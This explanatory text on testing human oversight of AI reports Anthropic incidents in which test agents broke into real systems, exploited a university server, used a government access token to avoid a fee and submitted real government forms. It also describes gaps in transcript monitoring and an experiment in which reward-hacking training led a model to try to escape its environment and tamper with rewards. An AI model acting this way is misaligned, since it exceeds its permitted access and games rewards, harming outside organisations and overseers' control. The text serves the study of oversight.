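*Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) describes how the company began reviewing transcripts, the records of what a model did in each run, in July. It started with cybersecurity tests, in which a model attacks a practice target. It then widened the search to other runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, looking first for incidents as severe as the break-ins it had already reported, and then for milder ones. A case such as a small model filling in a web form during a routine task would have come near the end of the search.

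Anthropic's August post helps explain why routine monitoring hadn't caught the tip earlier. The company monitored some high-risk evaluations, a few of them in real time, but it mostly ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. Nobody sees a run that falls outside the sample, however many reviewers the company employs.

The best-supported explanation is therefore that the monitoring tools that could have flagged the form didn't cover that kind of run. Unclear duties may have contributed. Anthropic admits that it overlooked evaluations in its security drive, and it would have been less likely to do so with a named owner for everything its test models send to outside websites. There is no direct evidence of a staff shortage. Companies often check only a sample because they lack the resources to check everything, but Anthropic doesn't give that as its reason.

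The other nine days passed because Anthropic checked the facts before warning the police. It says it told them "as soon as our technical review was complete". Checking first is sensible for a public report, but the police could have set the tip aside after a two-line warning on 29 September. A rule that the affected organisation gets a preliminary notice within one working day, with details to follow, would have removed most of this delay without extra staff.

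### Other unintended actions, and Anthropic's response

The tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In another, a model couldn't reach a tool on a university's website that it needed for a scientific analysis, so it exploited a flaw in the university's server to run commands there. A third model used an access token from a state agency's public dashboard to query a database without paying the fee. Anthropic considers these actions much less severe than the break-ins it had reported earlier, and judges that their real-world effect was minimal.

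Broken practice environments seem to encourage agents to look for workarounds. Cross (2026), in *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site*, reports that Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department in May and August, after the practice versions of the site failed to load. In August Anthropic had advised its testing partners to confirm that every task is solvable before starting, because agents that get stuck often look for another way. A test's staffing plan should cover this check as well as reading the results.

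Anthropic has switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. This is a safe stop, in the sense used earlier for robotaxis, and it gives the company time without requiring more reviewers. The company has also built a tool that blocked every case in the report when tested on them. That is a weak test, because the designers already knew those cases. Planting new kinds of forbidden action in test runs, as the agency does with errors, would better show what the tool misses.

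Conrad Stosz of Transluce, a laboratory that studies AI oversight, welcomed the disclosure but told TechCrunch that it "underscores the need for independent, credible, third-party verification". Rijo similarly criticizes Anthropic for investigating itself and for not reporting the number of incidents, how many transcripts it reviewed or the share of runs affected. Without those figures, nobody outside the company can tell whether the false tip was one failure in a thousand runs or one in a hundred million.

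The White House also responded. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) describes a directive telling AI firms to secure their systems, and Cross adds that companies must immediately disclose unauthorised behaviour by their agents. "Immediately" is still vague, because a company can't disclose what it hasn't found. A duty to disclose would have shortened the nine days between discovery and disclosure, but not the 72 days before discovery.

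### Searching 481 million transcripts

The earlier break-ins show confusion over duties more clearly. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), the company blamed a misunderstanding with a testing partner, which left the test environment connected to the internet. The models had been told there was no internet access. Neither side seems to have made sure of this, much as the hiring manager and the technician in the earlier example might each have relied on the other.

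Anthropic now asks partners to verify the isolation before every evaluation. They should also run a monitor throughout that ends the exercise and alerts a person if the model goes out of bounds. Ending the exercise automatically matters more than the alert, because the harm then doesn't depend on how quickly somebody reads a message.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the first search for incidents covered about 141,000 transcripts. Because the company wanted to disclose quickly, it had an AI agent do the searching, and the agent missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff noticed the omission in August while collecting records to share with METR. Those records contained a fourth break-in, from January, which had gone unnoticed for about seven months. Preparing for the outside review seems to have helped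 uncover it before the review began.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, picked out 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. People could not have done that review, which would take about 153,000 hours at one minute per transcript. That is a year's work for 145 people, if each works 220 days a year and does the 4.8 hours of casework a day assumed for the agency's reviewers.

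A company on this scale therefore has to rely on machines for the first look, which makes the quality of that look critical. The number of people matters mainly at the next stage, where someone has to judge what the machines have flagged. The wider search found all four known break-ins and nothing else as serious, which is reassuring because the known cases worked a little like seeded errors. But four cases are a very small test, since a search that caught only half of such incidents would still find all four about one time in sixteen. Reading a random sample of the 472 million transcripts that the first scan set aside would be a useful further check, for the same reason that the agency samples the cases its screening program releases.

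### When people can't keep up with the flags

Anthropic has described one part of its safety work where people became the bottleneck. It trains its models partly in reinforcement learning environments, which are practice tasks that automatically reward a model for succeeding. If a flaw in the task lets the model earn the reward by cheating, training teaches it to cheat. Automated monitors check the environments for such flaws, and a person decides what to do about each flag.

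By the spring of 2026, the company was producing environments faster than it could vet them, and problems were arising faster than it could fix them. In April it froze all changes for about a month and rebuilt the review process. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of the environments then in use. Each one needed a fix and a new certificate before it could enter another training run.

Stopping new work is the quickest way to clear a queue like this. Anthropic hasn't published its numbers, but suppose 50 flags arrive each day and reviewers can settle 40. After 20 working days, 200 are waiting. If nothing new arrives, the same reviewers clear them in five days. The freeze held up training, which is the company's main business, and managers under more pressure might have told the reviewers to hurry instead.

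The reviewers also dismissed some correct flags as false alarms, which left the flawed environments in training longer than they should have been. Anthropic doesn't explain why the reviewers made these mistakes. Its plans to tighten the rules for dismissing a flag and to make the monitors more precise suggest that false alarms were common, and people who see many false alarms learn to expect another. The reviewers may also have rushed because of the backlog. Having a second person re-examine a random sample of dismissed flags would show how often reviewers wrongly dismiss them, and would take far less time than reviewing every flag twice.

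An experiment suggests what such mistakes could lead to. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed environments. In simulations, it tried to break out of its test environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own rewards. The company's released models didn't behave as badly in the same simulations. Flawed environments were much more concentrated in this training than they would be if a tired reviewer missed a few, so the experiment shows the direction of the effect but not its likely size. Anthropic suspects, but hasn't shown, that flaws it failed to remove contributed to the summer's break-ins.

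### Agents that manage other agents

AI companies, like their customers, have a growing volume of AI work to check. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that OpenAI's agents produce more than three days of research output for every day that its human researchers work. If checking work took a fifth of the time needed to do it by hand, three days of output would take 0.6 of a researcher's day to check. If it took a third, checking would fill the whole day, and the researcher would have to check less or let another machine do some of the checking.

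Anthropic has reported that, in 2026, the share of its agent sessions spent managing and checking other agents rose from 10% to 22% in six months. The figure counts sessions, which may last a few minutes or many hours, and combines checking work with assigning it, so it doesn't show that oversight doubled. It also doesn't measure how much time people spend on oversight or how many errors anyone catches.

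A rising share also gives little information about the total number of sessions. If that total doubled over the same six months, sessions spent on managing and checking would have grown from 10 in every 100 to 44 in every 200. The remaining sessions, which produce the work that needs checking, would have grown from 90 to 156. To judge whether oversight is keeping up, an outsider would want to know what share of the agents' work a person examines, how long that takes, and how many planted errors human or agent checkers find.

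### The account OpenAI banned before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at a secondary school, and then killed herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier without telling the police.

The company's monitoring had worked up to that point. An automated system detected the account in June 2025. OpenAI told the Canadian government that it then sent the case to human reviewers, who had to decide whether the user had broken its rules and whether to refer her to the police. The Standard, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that about a dozen employees debated what to do. Some saw signs of real-world violence and urged the company's leaders to alert the authorities, but the leaders decided against it.

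OpenAI's stated reason was that the reviewers hadn't identified "credible and imminent planning", its threshold for a referral. The company had also argued that alerting the police more widely could cause unintended harm, and this concern has some merit. OpenAI hasn't published the real numbers, but as an invented example, suppose that 2,000 accounts a year reach human review for violent content and that two of the users are planning an attack. With a strict threshold, the company might refer 50 people to the police, including one of the two. With a looser one, it might refer 500, including both, but the police would have 450 more people to investigate, almost all of them harmless.

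Reviewers noticed the danger and passed it upwards, and people with the authority to act considered it, so lack of time or staff doesn't seem to have been the problem. The failure was in the threshold for making a referral, or in the leaders' judgment in applying it. More reviewers would have made no difference unless some of them had the power to make a referral themselves. The company could have given them that power for cases where, say, two trained reviewers independently saw a risk to life. Leaders could then have added information afterwards but not blocked the referral.

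OpenAI changed several of its rules. In a letter to Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for AI, the company promised a direct point of contact for Canadian police and better detection of people who repeatedly break its rules on violence, as Reuters reports in *OpenAI outlines steps to boost safety measures* (2026). The second promise responds to OpenAI's failure to detect a second account that the shooter opened after the ban, which it found only after the police had released her name. OpenAI also wrote that under its new referral rules it would report the June 2025 account if it discovered it today, according to CP24 (2026).

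Global News reports that OpenAI made its referral threshold "more flexible" several months before the letter of 26 February, on the advice of experts in mental health, behaviour and policing. If so, the looser rule was probably in force before the shooting, but the company had closed this case under the old rule and didn't refer it until after the shooting.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later apologised to the town for not alerting the police. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the apology "grossly insufficient", DW reports. Eby had already argued that AI companies can't be trusted to set their own thresholds, and wants a national minimum for all of them. A legal minimum would take some of the decision away from executives who also have to think about the company's reputation and its users' privacy. It would also need a deadline and a police unit able to handle the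 referrals, or the delay would move from the company to the police.

Any organisation that escalates cases can easily copy one precaution from this. When it lowers its threshold, somebody should review the serious cases it closed under the old one. If the invented agency began escalating suspicious payments at a lower level of doubt, the new rule would apply only to future alerts, and last month's would stay closed until a named person reopened them.

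## Checking whether the team can do its job

A team can miss many of the AI's errors even when it has enough reviewers and a clear duty table. Rigissa Megalokonomou, an economist who studies how teachers check AI grading, says in Monash University's *AI blind spot* (2026) that whether oversight works "tends to get assumed instead of being tested". The invented agency can test time, staffing and duties separately, mostly with records it already keeps. To learn whether its reviewers catch the AI's mistakes, it also has to plant errors among their real cases.

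### Testing time, staffing and duties

To test time, the agency compares how long reviewers spend on live cases with how long they took in the trial that set the six-minute requirement. It should compare the whole spread of times, because an average can hide a lot. In this invented example, the mean is six minutes in both columns:

| Time spent on a case | Trial | Live work |
|---|---|---|
| Under 2 minutes | 1% | 40% |
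| 2 to 4 minutes | 29% | 20% |
| 4 to 8 minutes | 50% | 15% |
| Over 8 minutes | 20% | 25% |

In live work, reviewers decide 480 of the day's 1,200 cases in under two minutes each, though the trial suggests that only about 12 are that simple. The mean is still six minutes because some reviewers leave files open during lunch. The agency should also look at acceptances separately, since each rejection takes eight minutes to record, which raises the average.

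Very short times are a sign that reviewers aren't checking properly, but long ones don't prove that they are, as the circuit-board experiment showed.

To check staffing, the agency should track the backlog at the end of each day, the longest wait, and the share of time staff are busy in the busiest hour. Averages mislead here too. If 1,199 applicants wait an hour and one waits three weeks, the average wait is still under an hour and a half. Four people on the alert desk are busy half the time when 30 alerts arrive in an hour, but 90% of the time when 54 do.

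Reviewers may hurry when the queue is long, so a manager has to look at decision times along with the backlog. A backlog that isn't growing is reassuring only if decision times also hold steady.

To check that duties are clear, someone from outside the team should ask each person separately who may stop the AI's recommendations, how to do it, and who decides if that person is away. In a group, people tend to agree with whoever answers first. If five of the 30 reviewers name someone other than the person in the duty table, they may report the next fault to the wrong person.

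A timed drill then shows whether people can do what they described. The agency might give one reviewer two test cases with the same misread payslip and time what follows:

| Step | Time allowed | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer reports the repeated mistake to the shift lead | 30 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Shift lead pauses decisions on payslip cases | No limit set | 55 minutes |
| Engineer and compliance officer hear of the pause | 1 hour | 2 hours 15 minutes |

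In this invented drill, the engineer was on leave and the shift lead had no phone number for the deputy. The drill also showed that the duty table sets no deadline for the pause itself. In 55 minutes the reviewers decide about 180 cases. Drills are most useful at awkward moments, such as a change of shift or a day when the shift lead is ill. The person in charge should actually press the pause button, using a test copy of the system if a real pause would delay applicants.

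### Seeding errors in the queue

The airport software mentioned earlier, which adds weapons to X-ray images, is one form of seeded-error testing. The European Commission adopted performance requirements for it in 2008. According to Agence Europe (2008), the Commission wanted a minimum and a maximum for the share of images containing a fictional threat, and a review of the criteria at least every two years. The EDPS's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) presents the airport method as a way to keep overseers of automated decisions alert.

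At the agency, the procedure could run as follows:

1. Collect mistakes the AI has really made, from the daily sample, appeals and complaints. Reproduce them in copies of closed applications, with invented names.
2. Include subtle errors as well as obvious ones, and wrong awards as well as wrong refusals.
3. Mix the copies into the ordinary queue at random times, about 12 a day, or one case in a hundred.
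4. List them in a record that reviewers can't see, and have the software block any letter or payment, whatever the reviewer decides.
5. Tell the reviewer straight after the decision that the case was a test, and show them the document that revealed the error.
6. At the end of the day, have someone outside the team confirm that every copy has left the queue, and remove the copies from the agency's statistics.

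Testing reviewers with copies of closed cases is safer than altering live ones because no applicant is waiting for the result. Telling reviewers at once that a case was a test saves them the eight minutes it takes to record a rejection. If the copies stayed in the statistics, 12 seeded errors could add about ten rejections to a normal daily total of 80, bringing it closer to the 105 at which the shift lead has to raise an alarm.

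Seeded errors must look real. For *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked 51 airport security officers to rate 600 test images from their own airport. The officers judged that 34% had a visual flaw, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through a shoe, or showed an unrealistic scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Officers at the airport detected 88% of the fictional threats on average, but that figure may overstate their ability if they recognised some of the images as fakes. The agency could likewise make a seeded error recognisable by leaving last year's date on a copied application.

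The check needs to include errors in both directions because people may not treat them alike. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, showed 1,339 Greek teachers a piece of student work with a wrong mark of 5 out of 10. Some saw work that deserved 8 and others saw work that deserved 2. The researchers told some that an AI had given the mark and others that a colleague had.

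When the mark was too low, teachers who thought it came from an AI were 22% further from the correct mark than those who thought it came from a colleague. When it was too high, the supposed source made no significant difference. Each teacher graded only one exercise, in a survey with nothing at stake, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other work. But an agency that tested its reviewers only with undeserved awards could miss that they are weak at catching undeserved refusals, which hurt applicants most.

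Seeding errors to measure how well people check may also help them check better. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), 102 students searched for a letter T that appeared in only 10% of images. When the researchers scattered 50 extra images containing a T among 250 ordinary ones, the students found more of the Ts in the ordinary images, without more false alarms. In a later experiment with two possible targets, the benefit for each target depended on how often the extra images contained it. The extra images therefore seem to have worked by making people expect that target more often, rather than through feedback alone.

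The agency shouldn't count on the same improvement, since one case in a hundred is far fewer than the one image in six that Becker and colleagues added. Their result also means reviewers may become good at catching the kinds of error the agency seeds but stay weak on others. The agency should therefore keep introducing new kinds of error and report separately how often reviewers catch each kind the first time they see it.

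### How much 60 seeded errors can show

Suppose the agency seeds 60 errors in a week and reviewers catch 48, or 80%. Chance affects that figure, because another 60 errors might have produced 45 or 51 catches. A 95% interval gives the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well. A formula by the statistician Edwin Wilson works well for small samples. Let p be the share caught and n the number of seeded errors. Then:

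Limits = [p + 1.92 ÷ n ± 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n + 0.96 ÷ n²)] ÷ (1 + 3.84 ÷ n)

With p at 0.8 and n at 60, this comes to (0.832 ± 0.106) ÷ 1.064, or about 68% to 88%. The whole range is below the agency's 90% target, so the agency can be fairly confident that the team is falling short without waiting for more data. If the AI makes 60 real errors of similar difficulty a day, reviewers are missing about 12 of them, and plausibly from 7 to 19. They would miss 4 if they performed as well as in the trial.

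| Seeded errors | Caught | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 12 | 55% to 93% |
| 60 | 48 | 68% to 88% |
| 240 | 192 | 74% to 85% |
| 960 | 768 | 77% to 82% |

Halving the width of the interval takes roughly four times as many errors. Sixty errors are enough to reveal a serious problem across the team, but each of the 25 reviewers would see only two or three, which is too few to judge any individual. At 12 errors a day across the team, it would take about 125 working days for each reviewer to see 60.

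At many European airports, officers whose detection rate falls below a set minimum must retrain and pass a test before they return to screening. If the agency applied a similar rule after five seeded errors, and failed anyone who missed two or more, a good reviewer who catches 90% of errors would fail about 8% of the time. In a team of 25 equally good reviewers, about two would fail through bad luck. Until each reviewer has been tested on more seeded errors, individual results are better suited to coaching. If many people miss the same kind of error, the screen or the instructions probably need changing.

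### Missed errors and false alarms

The agency already needed to count wrongly rejected recommendations in its trial, and this count can also help explain why its detection rate has fallen. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes analysing oversight with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people tell signals from noise. The theory separates sensitivity, which is how well someone can tell wrong outputs from right ones, from response bias, which is how readily they report an error given the same evidence.

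The usual measure of sensitivity is called d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(share of errors caught) − z(share of correct outputs rejected)

Here z turns a share into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.84 and 2% becomes −2.05. A team that catches 80% of errors and rejects 2% of correct recommendations has a d′ of 0.84 + 2.05, or about 2.9. The table compares some invented results, again with 60 wrong recommendations and 1,140 correct ones a day:

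| Team | Errors caught | Correct recommendations rejected | d′ | Errors missed per day | Wrong rejections per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the trial | 94% | 2% | 3.6 | 4 | 23 |
| Worse at spotting errors | 80% | 2% | 2.9 | 12 | 23 |
| Reluctant to reject | 80% | 0.3% | 3.6 | 12 | 3 |
| Worse at spotting errors, but quick to reject | 90% | 5.3% | 2.9 | 6 | 60 |

Two teams that both catch 80% of errors can need different remedies. A fall in d′, the measure of how well reviewers tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones, suggests a lack of time, documents or training. An unchanged d′ with very few rejections suggests that something discourages reviewers from rejecting. The team that rejects more readily meets the 90% target, but only by rejecting 60 correct recommendations a day.

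These figures are a rough guide because the formula assumes that the evidence for an error follows equally wide bell curves for right and wrong outputs. The agency also needs someone to re-examine a random sample of rejections to find out which were mistaken. Researchers have applied the theory to similar work. *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* describes two online experiments on how the design of information affects people's ability to check what an AI has extracted.

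Langer, Baum and Schlicker extend the approach to unfair outputs, but somebody first has to choose a standard of fairness. If the agency hasn't decided whether fairness means equal approval rates or equal error rates for two groups, nobody can say whether a reviewer who reports unfairness is right. The agency also can't assume that reviewers will correct unfair advice unprompted. The EDPS describes an EU study of 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending, who were no more likely to follow fair recommendations than unfair ones and tended to put their company's interests before fairness.

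### Why override rates and signatures aren't enough

Organisations often cite the override rate, the share of outputs that reviewers change or reject, because software records it automatically. An outside audit of VioGén, a Spanish system for assessing the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. The EDPS notes that this could reflect justified trust in the tool, but also raises doubts about whether officers used their own judgment.

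Even two teams with identical override rates can perform very differently:

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 56 of 60 | 30 of 60 |
| Correct recommendations rejected | 24 of 1,140 | 50 of 1,140 |
| Override rate | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Share of errors caught | 93% | 50% |
| Wrong decisions left after review | 28 | 80 |

If the agency released every recommendation without review, it would make 60 wrong decisions a day. By this measure, applicants are therefore worse off with Team B than with no reviewers. A manager who saw only the override rates couldn't tell the teams apart.

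Signed approvals are even weaker evidence of careful review. Cigna's doctors signed their refusals, and the testers who approved dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment would have left a complete record of approvals. Override rates are still useful for deciding what to look into. If one reviewer rejects 1% of recommendations and a colleague with similar cases rejects 9%, someone should re-examine a sample of each reviewer's cases.

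### Checklists or experiments

Inspectors have to judge from outside the organisation whether the oversight team can do its job. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways of testing whether an organisation meets the AI Act's oversight requirements. Langer, Lazar and Baum later developed this workshop paper into *On the complexities of testing for compliance with human oversight requirements* (2026).

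One way to assess an oversight team is with a checklist, which might cover whether overseers have been trained, whether they know about automation bias, and whether the system has a stop button. Checklists are cheap and familiar to auditors, but an organisation can satisfy every item without reducing any risk. Adding items doesn't solve this, because there is always another one to add, such as the maximum length of a session or the overseer's skills.

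The other way is to have overseers monitor the system for a set period and measure how many problems they detect and correct. This tests what the law is meant to achieve, but it requires people who can design and interpret such studies. The results may also be limited to the setting studied. A finding about radiologists, for example, may not apply to credit officers, or even to the same radiologists after a software update. Nobody has settled how often to repeat the test, including whether to do so after each update or change of staff.

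Langer, Lazar and Baum expect uncertainty to continue, especially for small businesses without a compliance department, until there are concrete standards. Meanwhile, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, because an organisation can always argue afterwards that its choices were the best available. They suggest combining the methods, for instance by running an experiment when a checklist gives unclear results.

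That trigger seems too narrow, because a checklist can give a clear result that is wrong. The agency could truthfully tick the boxes for training, awareness and a stop button while allowing reviewers only 2.4 minutes per case. An inspector would do better to require an experiment wherever errors could do serious harm. Seeded errors also make testing cheaper, since reviewers handle them during ordinary work. But the inspector should choose some of the errors, or the agency could pass by seeding easy ones.

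The Dagstuhl seminar proposed a wider set of measures, which Langer and colleagues list in their report. The last column shows how the agency might use them:

| What to evaluate | Measures proposed | Possible use at the agency |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation | Documentation, costs, overall success | Cost of each error caught |
| Overseers | Knowledge, motivation, efficiency, mental load | A short test on the AI's known faults |
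| AI system | Performance with and without oversight | Wrong decisions before and after review |
| Support tools | Ease of interpretation, help in detecting errors | Seeded errors caught with the old screen and the new one |
| Interventions | Time to resolution, coverage of delegation, alignment with protocols | Results of timed drills |

If the agency can do only one of these, it should compare performance with and without oversight, which would immediately reveal Team B's failings. The seminar's list doesn't include pass marks, so each organisation still has to decide what result is good enough.

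### What to do when a team fails

The right response depends on the cause. Suppose that illness has left the agency with 19 reviewers on duty instead of 25. They have about four and a half minutes per case, and reviewers in the trial caught 78% of errors at that pace, so lack of time would explain a result of 80%. The agency can then:

- Add staff. Six more reviewers on duty would restore the six minutes, but hiring and training them could take months.
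- Cut the volume. Nineteen people can properly check 912 cases a day, so the agency would hold back the other 288. This works immediately, but the backlog grows by 1,440 cases a week.
- Narrow the AI's use. If reviewers mostly miss errors in foreign documents, the agency can stop using the AI for those files. Staff then have to decide them from scratch, which may take longer than checking a recommendation.
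- Suspend the AI. This is the safest choice if reviewers miss serious errors of every kind and the agency can't quickly give them more time.

In the head-scan example by Gaube and colleagues, a hospital committee limits the AI to certain patient groups. A clinical lead who suspends the AI also informs the hospital's digital team and the vendor. Such restrictions protect patients while someone looks for a lasting solution.

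The agency should set its thresholds before it sees any results, because managers with a long queue will be tempted to explain away a bad result. It might cut the volume within a day if the whole interval lies below 90%, and suspend the AI if the whole interval lies below 70%. After any remedy, it should seed another 60 errors, including kinds that reviewers haven't seen before. If the drill failed, the agency can correct the duty table and repeat the drill the same week.

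### Whether to use AI before its oversight has passed a test

In a 2022 paper, the policy researcher Ben Green argued that governments shouldn't rely on human oversight that nobody has shown to work. Green examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. He concluded that people often can't do what the policies expect of them, and that the policies make faulty systems look acceptable. He wants agencies to produce evidence that their planned oversight works, and to submit that evidence to public review before they adopt an algorithm.

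According to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, suggested unsafe or incorrect ones in a number of cases. Its providers relied on oncologists to catch the mistakes, but many oncologists lacked the time, the tools or enough understanding of the system to challenge it.

One reply is that imperfect review can still be much better than none. Sterz and colleagues note that human operators have caught errors by automated systems. For example, a 2020 study by De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova found that staff who screened calls about child abuse with the help of a risk score were less likely to follow the score when a technical fault had made it wrong. The Greek teachers also improved on an AI's harsh mark, even when they gave it too much weight. The AI's mark was 3 points too low, while the teachers' marks were on average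 about 1.6 points from the correct one.

The agency's figures show when this reply holds. A team that catches 80% of errors and wrongly rejects 2% of correct recommendations leaves 35 wrong decisions a day, compared with 60 if the AI worked alone. Dismissing those reviewers and keeping the AI would add 25 wrong decisions a day. Dismissing Team B would remove 20. (These totals count every wrong decision equally, although a wrong refusal may do far more harm than a wrong award.)

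Green would keep the algorithm out of use until there is evidence to support its oversight, so the agency also has to know how well its staff decide cases without it. If they would get 100 of the 1,200 cases wrong, suspending the algorithm would do more harm than keeping it under flawed review, but if they would get 20 wrong, the agency should suspend it. Few organisations will know this error rate unless they measured it before introducing the algorithm.

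Green's rule is therefore easiest to defend for a new system, when the old way of working is still in place and waiting does little harm. The agency could start with 100 cases a day, give each the full six minutes, and expand only once its reviewers had met the target for catching seeded errors. For a system already in use, the agency should compare all three arrangements before stopping anything, and reduce the number of cases during the comparison.
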